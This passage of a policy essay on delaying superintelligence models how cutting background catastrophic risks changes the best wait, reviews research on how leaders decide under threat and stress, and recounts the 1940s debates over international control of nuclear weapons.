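In Binder's example, the risk of building superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Cutting the background hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent lengthens the best wait from 17 years to 39. The table shows the effect of smaller cuts.

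| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.75% | 20 years | 80% |
| 0.5% | 24 years | 85% |
| 0.2% | 32 years | 92% |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 95% |

To get the full benefit, tools would have to cut the total danger from all sources tenfold. Suppose engineered pathogens and nuclear war each accounted for half of a 1 percent hazard. Tools that prevented half of the biological catastrophes would add less than three years to the best wait. Even perfect biological defences would leave a hazard of 0.5 percent and a best wait of 24 years. A tenfold cut would therefore require reducing the nuclear danger too.

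When the tools come into use matters as much as how good they are. Suppose the hazard stays at 1 percent a year until the tools are ready and then drops to 0.1 percent. If they are ready in 10 years, people who wait the full 39 years have an 87 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 95 percent if the tools work from the start. If the tools take 20 years, the chance is 80 percent. If they take more than about 24 years, people do better to build superintelligence in year 17, before the tools arrive. Judging by the American screening rules, delays this long seem realistic.

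These figures are based on a hazard of 1 percent a year, which is much higher than most estimates of existential risk from dangers other than AI. On Ord's estimates, the hazard is about 0.077 percent a year and the best wait is already about 42 years. Tools that halved the risk from engineered pandemics would lengthen that wait by only two or three years and raise the chance of a good outcome by less than one percentage point. That benefit is still large compared with the cost of better vaccines and screening.

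Tools that strengthened the ban on superintelligence might add more time for deliberation than any medical advance. In the earlier example of a ban that can fail, lowering its failure rate from 2 percent a year to 1 percent lengthened the best wait from 16 years to 22. Software that helped inspectors find hidden data centres might lower the failure rate, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Tools for attackers, and tools that act

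Many of the same tools would help attackers, because a model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. In work published in August 2026, researchers used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and might help treat disease, but the work also shows that AI can help design complete viruses. If tools doubled the background hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, the best wait in Binder's example would fall from 39 years to 32.

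For now, the weaknesses of AI models give some protection. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the laboratory trial with beginners and found that the models often gave them wrong advice. That protection will shrink as the models improve. It is safer to rely on tools that are of little use to an attacker, such as DNA screening, outbreak detection and better ventilation. Governments could speed up work on these tools and restrict general biological models to people they have vetted, although nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

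A harder problem for a tool-only period is that strong tools tend to become agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that customers would prefer systems that act, because these can do more work and can learn by choosing what to try next. The evidence since then mostly supports him. The finalists' systems in DARPA's contest worked without human help. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, cutting the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

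If a ban covered every system of this kind, defenders would lose some of their best tools, while criminals could keep using downloaded agents. Aguirre's rule would avoid part of this problem, because a program that only repairs code, even without human supervision, would not be general enough to be banned. But today's most capable systems for finding flaws are general models, so regulators would have to either allow exceptions for defence or accept weaker protection. Each exception would keep some company improving general agents, which might bring superintelligence closer.

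### Whether tools could bring existential security

If tool AI could make humanity secure before anyone built superintelligence, people could return to Ord's original order and reflect without hurry. But a reflection lasting thousands of years would require very low risk. A 99 percent chance of surviving ten thousand years requires a yearly risk of about one in a million, and Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone is ten times that. Even perfect defences against disease would therefore not be enough while countries kept large nuclear arsenals. AI can help inspectors verify disarmament, but governments have to choose to disarm first. Alexander's suggestion that aligned AIs should control nuclear weapons would address the danger more directly, but an AI with the power to refuse a president's order would be much more than a tool.

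Any security people achieved would also need constant upkeep. Nielsen argues that a civilisation can never solve safety once and for all, and must keep supplying it as its technology becomes more powerful. For example, a later administration can revise the new screening policy, and the standards agency will do its part only if it has the money. As far as Monrad and his colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines that make DNA inside laboratories.

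Nielsen does not think this is hopeless. Violence has declined over several centuries even though people's power to do harm has grown, and governments have dealt with dangers such as the hole in the ozone layer by creating new institutions. Those institutions did much of what markets would not have done.

A deliberation lasting decades needs much less than full existential security. A 99 percent chance of surviving 50 years requires a background hazard of about 0.02 percent a year, roughly a quarter of Ord's figure. Eliminating engineered pandemics would lower Ord's figure to about 0.04 percent. The rest of the reduction would have to come from other risks, including unidentified ones, which nobody can yet design a tool to address.

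## How well do people decide under threat and time pressure?

In Binder's model, waiting is worthwhile because the risk of building superintelligence falls as people learn more. How much they learn depends partly on how well they think, and during a tool-only period they would be living with the dangers that tool AI had failed to remove. Most research on decisions under danger concerns emergencies lasting days or weeks, and a danger lasting decades may affect people differently.

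### Crises and slower dangers

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time to decide before the situation changes, and takes the leaders by surprise. These criteria depend on how the leaders see the situation. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed American ground troops early that Friday.

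Hermann varied the three features to get eight types of situation, four of which involve a high threat. The table gives one of his examples for each of these four, all from the point of view of American leaders.

| Type | Time | Expected | Example | How he thought governments would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Short | No | The attack on South Korea, 1950 | A few top officials choose with little new information, and may overreact or underreact |
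| Innovative | Long | No | Britain's notice in 1947 that it would stop aiding Greece | Able people search widely, and new ideas get a hearing |
| Reflexive | Short | Yes | The Berlin blockade, 1948 | Officials carry out a plan they already have |
| Deliberative | Long | Yes | The Soviet atomic bomb and the communist victory in China, 1949 | Many agencies study the problem, commit themselves to rival answers and bargain hard |

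Hermann offered these as hypotheses for others to test. A tool-only period would be closest to his deliberative type, but in his example of that type, a crisis cut the deliberation short. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the communists won in China, American officials wrote a strategy paper that recommended a large increase in military spending. The Truman administration argued over it through the spring of 1950, until the attack on South Korea settled the matter.

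Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, use a later definition of crisis that replaces surprise with uncertainty, so that a crisis needs threat, uncertainty and urgency. People deciding about superintelligence would face threat and uncertainty throughout. Their situation would become a crisis once it became urgent, which can happen within a day.

### What stress does to judgement

Psychologists have long found that moderate stress improves performance on many tasks and severe stress harms it, so a graph of performance against stress looks like an upside-down U. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, warns that the curve has limited practical value because the turning point differs between people, tasks and occasions. Someone who knows the result can nearly always fit the curve to it afterwards.

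George, a political scientist at Stanford, summarised how severe stress affects people making complicated decisions. They overlook important parts of the situation and fall back on solutions that worked before. They tolerate ambiguity less well, so they decide too early. They think less about distant consequences and side effects. They tend to believe that they have few options left, while their opponent could still prevent a disaster.

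Ole Holsti, another political scientist, found most of these effects when he studied the documents of European governments from the summer of 1914. As stress rose, messages multiplied, and leaders often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They saw fewer and fewer choices for themselves and their allies, but thought their adversaries were relatively free to act. As a result, they felt less and less responsible for the consequences. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a related distortion in British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers of 1914. Writers exaggerated the language of power when reporting the other side's statements and played it down when reporting their own side's. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Governments racing to build superintelligence could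 easily repeat the mistake of 1914, each believing that only the other could stop.

Organisations may react to danger in a similar way. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that when their vital interests are threatened, individuals, groups and organisations all use fewer channels of information, and control passes to fewer people, higher up. Both effects push them towards the response they know best, which is useful if that response suits the new danger. They called this tendency threat-rigidity, and based the theory on a review of earlier research, not new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reports that management scholars have cited the theory widely but often departed from its assumptions, and that it remains unclear which threats produce rigidity and in what conditions.

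This narrowing appeared in an experiment in which 101 students solved decision problems on a computer, some of them under threat of electric shock. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. How students searched was correlated with whether they answered correctly. Nobody had a time limit, so the threat alone was enough to cut the search short. This suggests that a long deliberation won't necessarily be careful if the people deliberating feel threatened.

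In experiments, stress makes decisions slightly worse on average. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 data sets on decisions under uncertainty, with 1,829 participants, and found that people under stress made somewhat worse decisions and took more risks in pursuit of rewards. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of an unstressed group to about the 43rd percentile. It was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a mistake, and close to zero in the others. In a separate meta-analysis the same year, Grant Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

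Experiments have found errors in different directions. In *Risk-avoidant decision making increased by threat of electric shock*, Clark, Li and colleagues (2012) had 65 adults gamble while a red screen warned them of a possible shock. The warning made them more cautious. In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) suspected that earlier results were mixed partly because the threat was usually a distraction from the task, so he built a virtual world in which the danger was part of the decision. Participants under threat took longer to improve and scored lower at the end. They were less likely to stick with a choice and responded more to short-term rewards, so rigidity did not explain their poorer performance. In a second task, people under threat learned faster from feedback, which helps in some conditions and hurts in others.

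Together, these results suggest that danger makes people slightly worse at comparing options carefully, but they don't show that it makes people consistently reckless or timid.

### When pressure helps

Some pressure improves decisions. *Decisions Under Distress*, an article in the journal *Psychological Science*, distinguishes a challenge, in which people find a situation demanding but think they can cope, from a threat, in which the demands seem greater than their resources. Control seems to matter in a similar way. In two experiments on a test of attention, people who had learned that they could control events did best when they felt moderately stressed. Among people who had faced uncontrollable events, the amount of stress they felt did not predict how well they did. (In the experiment with electric shocks, by contrast, it made no difference whether the students could control the stress.)

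Deadlines can also help people finish and agree. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) paid students to proofread three texts, and those with evenly spaced deadlines caught more errors than those with a single deadline at the end. When Alvin Roth and his co-authors (1988) had people bargain over money under a deadline, many agreements came in the last few seconds. Conceding early gives something away, so both sides wait until further delay would lose them the deal.

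Aguirre and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence propose bans of no fixed length, which would not create this kind of pressure. Governments could create it by setting deadlines for partial decisions, such as which safety tests a system would have to pass. Setting a date for lifting the ban would be more dangerous, because the ban would end then even if the safety research had failed.

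### Groups of leaders

The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s. He argued that members of a close group under strain can come to value agreement so much that they stop testing their plans. They overestimate their own competence, pressure doubters and mistake silence for consent. George adds that this can happen without bullying, because members who are frightened by the decision support one another and take comfort in agreement instead of checking their plans.

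Janis developed the theory of groupthink from American failures, including the neglected defence of Pearl Harbor and the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found that hundreds of publications had cited the theory but only tens had reported research on it, most of which partly supported it. Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most ambitious of those based on history. They compared accounts of ten decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink and agreed with Janis about which of his cases fitted. They also found that groupthink was strongly linked to poor procedures and organisation, but not to close ties among members or a provocative situation.

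Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether good procedure leads to good results. They checked how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War for seven symptoms of poor procedure, such as considering too few alternatives or searching badly for information. Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

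A correlation like this might arise in other ways. An easy crisis gives leaders time to follow good procedure and also tends to end well. Historians who know that a decision failed may look harder for flaws in how leaders made it. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. The study covered 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with 21 experts rating the outcomes. It found that features of the situation mattered very little, while the group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcome.

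If that is right, governments could do a good deal to protect their judgement during a dangerous period, because they can choose their own procedures. Permanent organisations generally make fewer errors under stress than groups put together for the occasion, and previous experience of a task helps most. Plotnick, Turoff and colleagues (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, also recommend the training that airlines give their crews and the practices of organisations that run hazardous systems safely. A body that will one day have to judge whether superintelligence is safe enough to build would be better prepared if its members had worked together for years on smaller questions.

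### The Cuban missile crisis

Janis considered the Cuban missile crisis a model of good decision-making. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and a group of advisers debated for six days before he announced a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without a war. The researcher Clark McCauley later argued that the group had made two decisions. It settled quickly on a tough military response, with very little argument about whether force was necessary, and then considered carefully what form the response should take. McCauley thought the first decision was a case of groupthink.

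An official from the administration told George in 1984 that two important advisers in the group had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Others noticed and took over from them. Replacing a failing leader is much harder. George also lists leaders who broke down during or after a crisis, including Stalin after the German invasion of 1941 and the British prime minister Anthony Eden after Suez.

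Psychologists have tried to measure the quality of leaders' reasoning by scoring their words for integrative complexity, which is how far a passage recognises more than one legitimate point of view and connects them. A flat assertion gets 1, and a passage that sets out two reasonable positions gets 3. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. The scores were lower in the two that led to war, in 1914 and 1950, than in the three that ended peacefully, in 1911, 1948 and 1962. As the climax approached, the scores fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. Suedfeld, Tetlock and a colleague also found that United Nations speeches about the Middle East tended to become simpler in the months before a war there.

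*The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that Kennedy's advisers kept a moderate level of complexity in their thinking through even the most dangerous moments. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that complexity rose as the group weighed its options, then fell as the options ran out without a solution. It did not fall for John and Robert Kennedy, who, according to Suedfeld, were the only members of the group who knew of a secret understanding that the United States would later withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Perhaps the brothers could keep thinking clearly because they could see a way out.

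Complex reasoning is not proof of good judgement. Suedfeld and his co-authors point out that Neville Chamberlain reasoned in a more complex way than Hitler at Munich in 1938, yet Hitler outmanoeuvred him. Leaders may also simplify their words on purpose, to show an opponent that they will not give way. Researchers have tested this by comparing leaders' public statements with their private papers. Two studies found that leaders simplified only in public, as one would expect if it were deliberate, but three did not.

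Morrison (2024), in *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, used software to score a much larger set of texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders since the nineteenth century. Lower complexity scores were associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. The scores did not significantly predict who started the violence or how well a country did in the end. The automated scoring is a weakness, since Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found that software was faster than human scorers but inaccurate enough that human scoring was worth the extra effort for predicting how a crisis will end.

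The missile crisis has also become harder to reconcile with the view that good procedure is enough. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that Herek and his co-authors had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. They replied in the same issue of the journal. The missile crisis was the best documented of their 19 cases, so mistakes about it suggest mistakes in the others too.

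American leaders learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against the invasion that some advisers favoured. No procedure would have revealed this at the time. Kennedy and his advisers could debate for six days because he kept the missiles secret from the public. A public debate about superintelligence could not gain time in that way.

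### Danger that lasts for decades

A lasting danger does not force anyone to decide quickly, so people may never decide at all. George describes a form of avoidance in which a leader seizes on the fact that nothing has to be done today, puts the problem out of mind, and gives up the chance to gather information or make plans. This is more tempting in a tool-only period than in any crisis, because most days would not require a decision.

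People may also stop noticing the danger. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that more American households bought flood insurance in the year after a large flood, but that the number then steadily fell to its earlier level. The risk of flooding had not fallen. Nuclear war is harder to keep in mind than flooding, since nobody has experienced a large-scale one. A public that had lived safely under a ban on superintelligence for twenty years might see little reason to keep paying for inspectors.

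Lasting danger also produces crises. In 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told a Senate subcommittee that the world had seen 47 international political crises since 1961, more than eight a year. Hermann estimated that the United States was involved in about a third of them, and later wrote that a war between the superpowers seemed far more likely to grow out of a crisis than a sudden attack. Quincy Wright thought that more crises made war more likely, whereas Charles McClelland thought that leaders learned from each one to handle the next. George reports that organisations in perpetual crisis become worse at searching for information.

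Only a few of these crises would raise the question of superintelligence. But suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of one that forces a quick decision about it, for example because a government has found a rival's hidden data centre. Over a 30-year ban, the chance of at least one such crisis would be 45 percent. If one came, much of the value of the deliberation would depend on what people had already prepared.

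Preparation can help officials act quickly in an emergency. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift to Berlin by early April 1948, so when the Soviet Union stopped traffic to the city on 24 June, he could call for one to begin the next day. In Hermann's terms, this turned a crisis into a reflexive situation. But officials may also carry out a plan that no longer fits the situation. George thinks this becomes more likely when crises are frequent, and that secret plans get less scrutiny from people who might see their faults. Governments preparing for the collapse of a ban would therefore do better to discuss most of their plans openly, with one another and in public.

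Prolonged strain can also wear down individuals. Suedfeld and his co-authors describe a study of letters by Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general. The letters' average complexity fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 by Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army weakened, and recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. Lee was fighting a losing war, so his case is better evidence about exhaustion than about background danger. The recovery is encouraging because it implies that strain had suppressed his ability without destroying it.

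### Threat, norms and emergency powers

Danger may also change whole societies. Michele Gelfand and co-authors (2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations about how strict their social norms were and how much deviance people tolerated. Nations with stricter norms tended to have more autocratic governments, less open media, and histories of dense population, territorial conflict, scarce resources, disease and natural disasters. A strict society might be good at enforcing a ban on superintelligence, since its members would be less willing to break rules, but it would probably be worse at debating whether the ban was right. However, these are correlations, and many of the threats go back centuries, so they do not show that a few decades of danger would make a tolerant society strict.

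In the 1990s, psychologists found that Americans who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Their theory was that people defend their culture more strongly when they remember that they will die. The replication project Many Labs 4 (2022) repeated one of these experiments with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the test. Defenders of the theory objected that many of the laboratories had used too few people. Even so, these experiments are now too weak a basis for claiming that reminders of nuclear war or extinction make people more nationalistic.

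There is better evidence that emergencies shift power to the executive, as threat-rigidity theory predicts. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use military force, with one vote against across both houses. Presidents relied on that authority for two decades. In a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Countries that declare emergencies are often in trouble already, so the emergency may not have caused all of the decline.

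An emergency could change who decides about superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would not be lifted without strong public support. If a pandemic or a war came first, a president with emergency powers might make the decision, perhaps in secret and for military reasons. A law could require that a decision to build superintelligence wait until the emergency ended, but a government that feared losing a war would be strongly tempted to break it.

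### From cabinet rooms to a public debate

George and Holsti warned against applying laboratory results directly to political leaders. The participants are usually students, often working alone on simple tasks, whereas leaders have experience, advisers and organisations. Research on either group is even harder to apply to a worldwide debate, in which millions of people would take part over many years and most would feel no more than occasional worry. They could also correct one another's mistakes, which a president's advisers often cannot do in a week.

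A few studies look at people who aren't making decisions in a crisis. Suedfeld and his co-authors report that the complexity of published writing falls when a society is under severe stress, even in work unrelated to the crisis by people such as novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association. War or the threat of war seems to have this effect even on people with no part in resolving it. If so, a dangerous decade might make the public argument about superintelligence less nuanced even without time pressure. The studies cover well-known writers, and nobody has shown the same change in ordinary citizens.

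The same literature gives some idea of what improves public argument. Students wrote more complex essays when they expected to discuss their ideas with someone whose opinions they did not know. They wrote simpler essays for an audience they knew disagreed with them than for one they knew agreed. But accountability also made people more inclined to put off decisions or pass them to someone else. Laycock, who studied British soldiers and civilians, adds that people who fear being judged badly on their performance may be less willing to deal with complexity, and that training designed to teach rather than grade them can reduce this effect.

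People also reason in more complex ways when they hold two conflicting values. In a dispute over logging in British Columbia, the provincial government and its scientific panel wanted both jobs and forests, and made more complex arguments than the environmental campaigners or the timber companies. A debate about superintelligence mainly between people who fear it and companies that sell it would probably involve simpler reasoning than one among people who both want its benefits and fear its dangers.

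Institutions can encourage more complex reasoning. Canadian members of parliament from the governing party usually gave more complex speeches than the opposition, and everyone's speeches became simpler during election campaigns. When no party had a majority, speeches on both sides became more complex, because neither side could pass anything without the other. An international body in which no country could lift a ban on superintelligence alone might have the same effect on governments, though its members could also block decisions for years.

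## What did nuclear deliberations during an arms race achieve?

From 1944, scientists and governments argued about how to control nuclear weapons while they or their rivals were building them. Like people in a tool-only period, they had to make lasting decisions while other dangers continued, but they had no agreement to halt the dangerous work while they deliberated. They debated whether an international body should control atomic energy, whether to build the hydrogen bomb and, after the Cuban missile crisis, how to limit nuclear tests and the spread of weapons.

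In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe study the debate on international control of nuclear weapons for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They warn that it is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. They therefore focus more on how people reasoned during the debate than on how it ended.

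### How long would the American lead last?

The first proposals were secret. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on joint control before any country had a bomb to give up. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, recommended international inspection. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years.

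Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a similar estimate in June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) looked for ways the United States could stay safe without an agreement. They thought secrecy would fail because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Trying to control the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own. Building more and better bombs would not help, since a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first. The only other protection they could think of was moving industry and people out of the big cities, and they doubted there was much time for that.

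In the Franck Report of June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists predicted that an arms race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. They wanted the government to show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. If officials thought an agreement was hopeless, the scientists saw even more reason to keep the bomb secret for a while, since each year of secrecy would delay the race. The government held no such demonstration and dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

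| Who made the estimate | When | How long the American lead would last |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years at most |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years for others to overcome the head start, eight to ten to draw even |
| The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report | March 1946 | The situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years |
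| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Chicago scientists' estimate of how long this would take was about right, and Groves's was five times too long.

Estimates of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last affected what people were willing to offer. Someone who expected it to last four years had little to lose by trading it away and had to do so soon, while someone who expected twenty years could wait or insist on terms the other side would probably refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

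Secrecy protected Groves's estimate from criticism. The estimate depended on his belief that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 percent of output, but he did not explain his reasoning because the buying programme was a state secret. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard, one of the Chicago seven, thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. Yet Groves supported publishing an official account of how the bomb was made, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

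### Inspection first or disarmament first?

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Four were executives or administrators and the fifth was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They began with very different views and expected only to list the alternatives, but within a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

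This is an encouraging example of deliberation under pressure. The five participants had a narrow question, unlimited access to the relevant secret information and no duty to defend an earlier position. But they were all Americans, and nobody in Moscow went through the same process.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors could not stop countries with rival nuclear programmes from cheating. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread the plants across several countries. If a government seized the plants on its own territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants with which to respond.

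Under the plan, countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists called this impractical as soon as the plan became public, and later experience has confirmed their view.

According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the proposed international authority would have to take control of raw materials first. Governments would negotiate the rest of the timetable, including when the United States would give up its bombs. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the start. The committee estimated that sharing the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year programme. If the plan broke down partway, the United States would still have bomb plants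 on its own soil.

That reassured Americans, but it was what the Soviet government objected to. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had kept the outline of the consultants' plan but made it harder for Moscow to accept by insisting that violators be punished without fail and have no veto to protect them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival treaty, which the commission issued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, gives the treaty's deadlines.

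| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources, including those in the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States keeps them until a late stage | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, with no Security Council veto | National laws, passed within six months, and possible Security Council sanctions |
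| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Gromyko's and Baruch's plans each required one side to expose itself first. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

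The stages could have been fairer, but inspection was also a problem. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have produced a list of targets for an attack on the Soviet programme. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from August 1946, Gromyko said that inspection's importance was greatly exaggerated and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. Franck and his colleagues had answered this a year earlier, writing that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" when a nation's whole existence is at stake.

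Meanwhile, the United States kept testing nuclear weapons, exploding two bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 and 25 July 1946. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, it had only about seven bombs at the end of that year. Rivalry between the navy and the air force was a major reason for the tests, but Soviet newspapers took them as evidence that American talk of disarmament was not serious. A government that develops a technology while negotiating to ban it should expect others to doubt its sincerity.

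On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could veto any plan in the Security Council, its abstention in effect ended this one. The talks continued, and in January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and international control take effect at the same time. This narrowed the dispute over sequence, but the Soviet Union still refused to let inspectors interfere in its internal affairs. By then it had its own bombs, so it too would have given something up by disarming first. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find in 1946.

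### Sincere offer or propaganda?

Some people who worked on the American proposal were certainly sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants believed their plan could work. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published in the early 1970s to inform later arms talks, calls the proposal "an early, serious attempt" at control.

Baruch's motives are less clear. He refused to be a mere messenger for the consultants, and he probably also wanted to limit the risk to the United States and leave room for private mining companies. At least one historian thinks he designed the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe instead conclude that Baruch and his advisers offered the most they thought safe, and preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the American lead to last for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement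 and continued the talks mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for their failure.

In an American telegram of 26 June 1946, later published by the State Department, the writer suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons, not only atomic ones, in return for unhampered inspection. The writer thought the result would be wonderful if the Soviet Union accepted, and that a refusal would expose its pretensions. But the writer wanted the United States to make the offer only if it could do so "in all sincerity". Such an offer can be sincere and still be good propaganda, so it is hard to tell from the offer alone what a government would have done if the other side had accepted.

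After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own. Soviet documents introduced in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet Union hoped to embarrass the United States and learn about its programme.

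People who blame haste can cite considerable evidence that the deliberations were muddled. Secrecy prevented wide discussion before Hiroshima, and afterwards officials had to deliberate while also negotiating the peace. Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945, and Truman made him put them back. Scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of 1946 fighting over a law to put domestic atomic energy under civilian control.

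Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless think a clearer and better-informed process would probably have failed too, because there were so many other causes of failure. They can imagine success only in a very different history, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, the two powers had clashed less over Europe and Asia, or leaders had feared an arms race far more than they did. That seems right about 1946, but it leaves open what approaching the Soviets in 1944, as Bohr wanted, might have achieved. They already had spies in the Manhattan Project by then, so it is hard to be optimistic.

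The deliberators' views also changed during the wait. A spy scandal in February 1946 turned much of the public against sharing anything with Moscow. By 1947, Oppenheimer, who had drafted most of the consultants' plan, was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks. As hopes of agreement faded, some generals and writers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, called for threatening war. War weariness and doubts that an attack would work weighed against attacking. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and few planners knew where Soviet atomic plants were.

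### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 raised the question of whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that would release energy by fusing light atoms. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Conant and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. When it met at the end of October, all eight members present advised against an urgent programme to build the bomb, though they thought one would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

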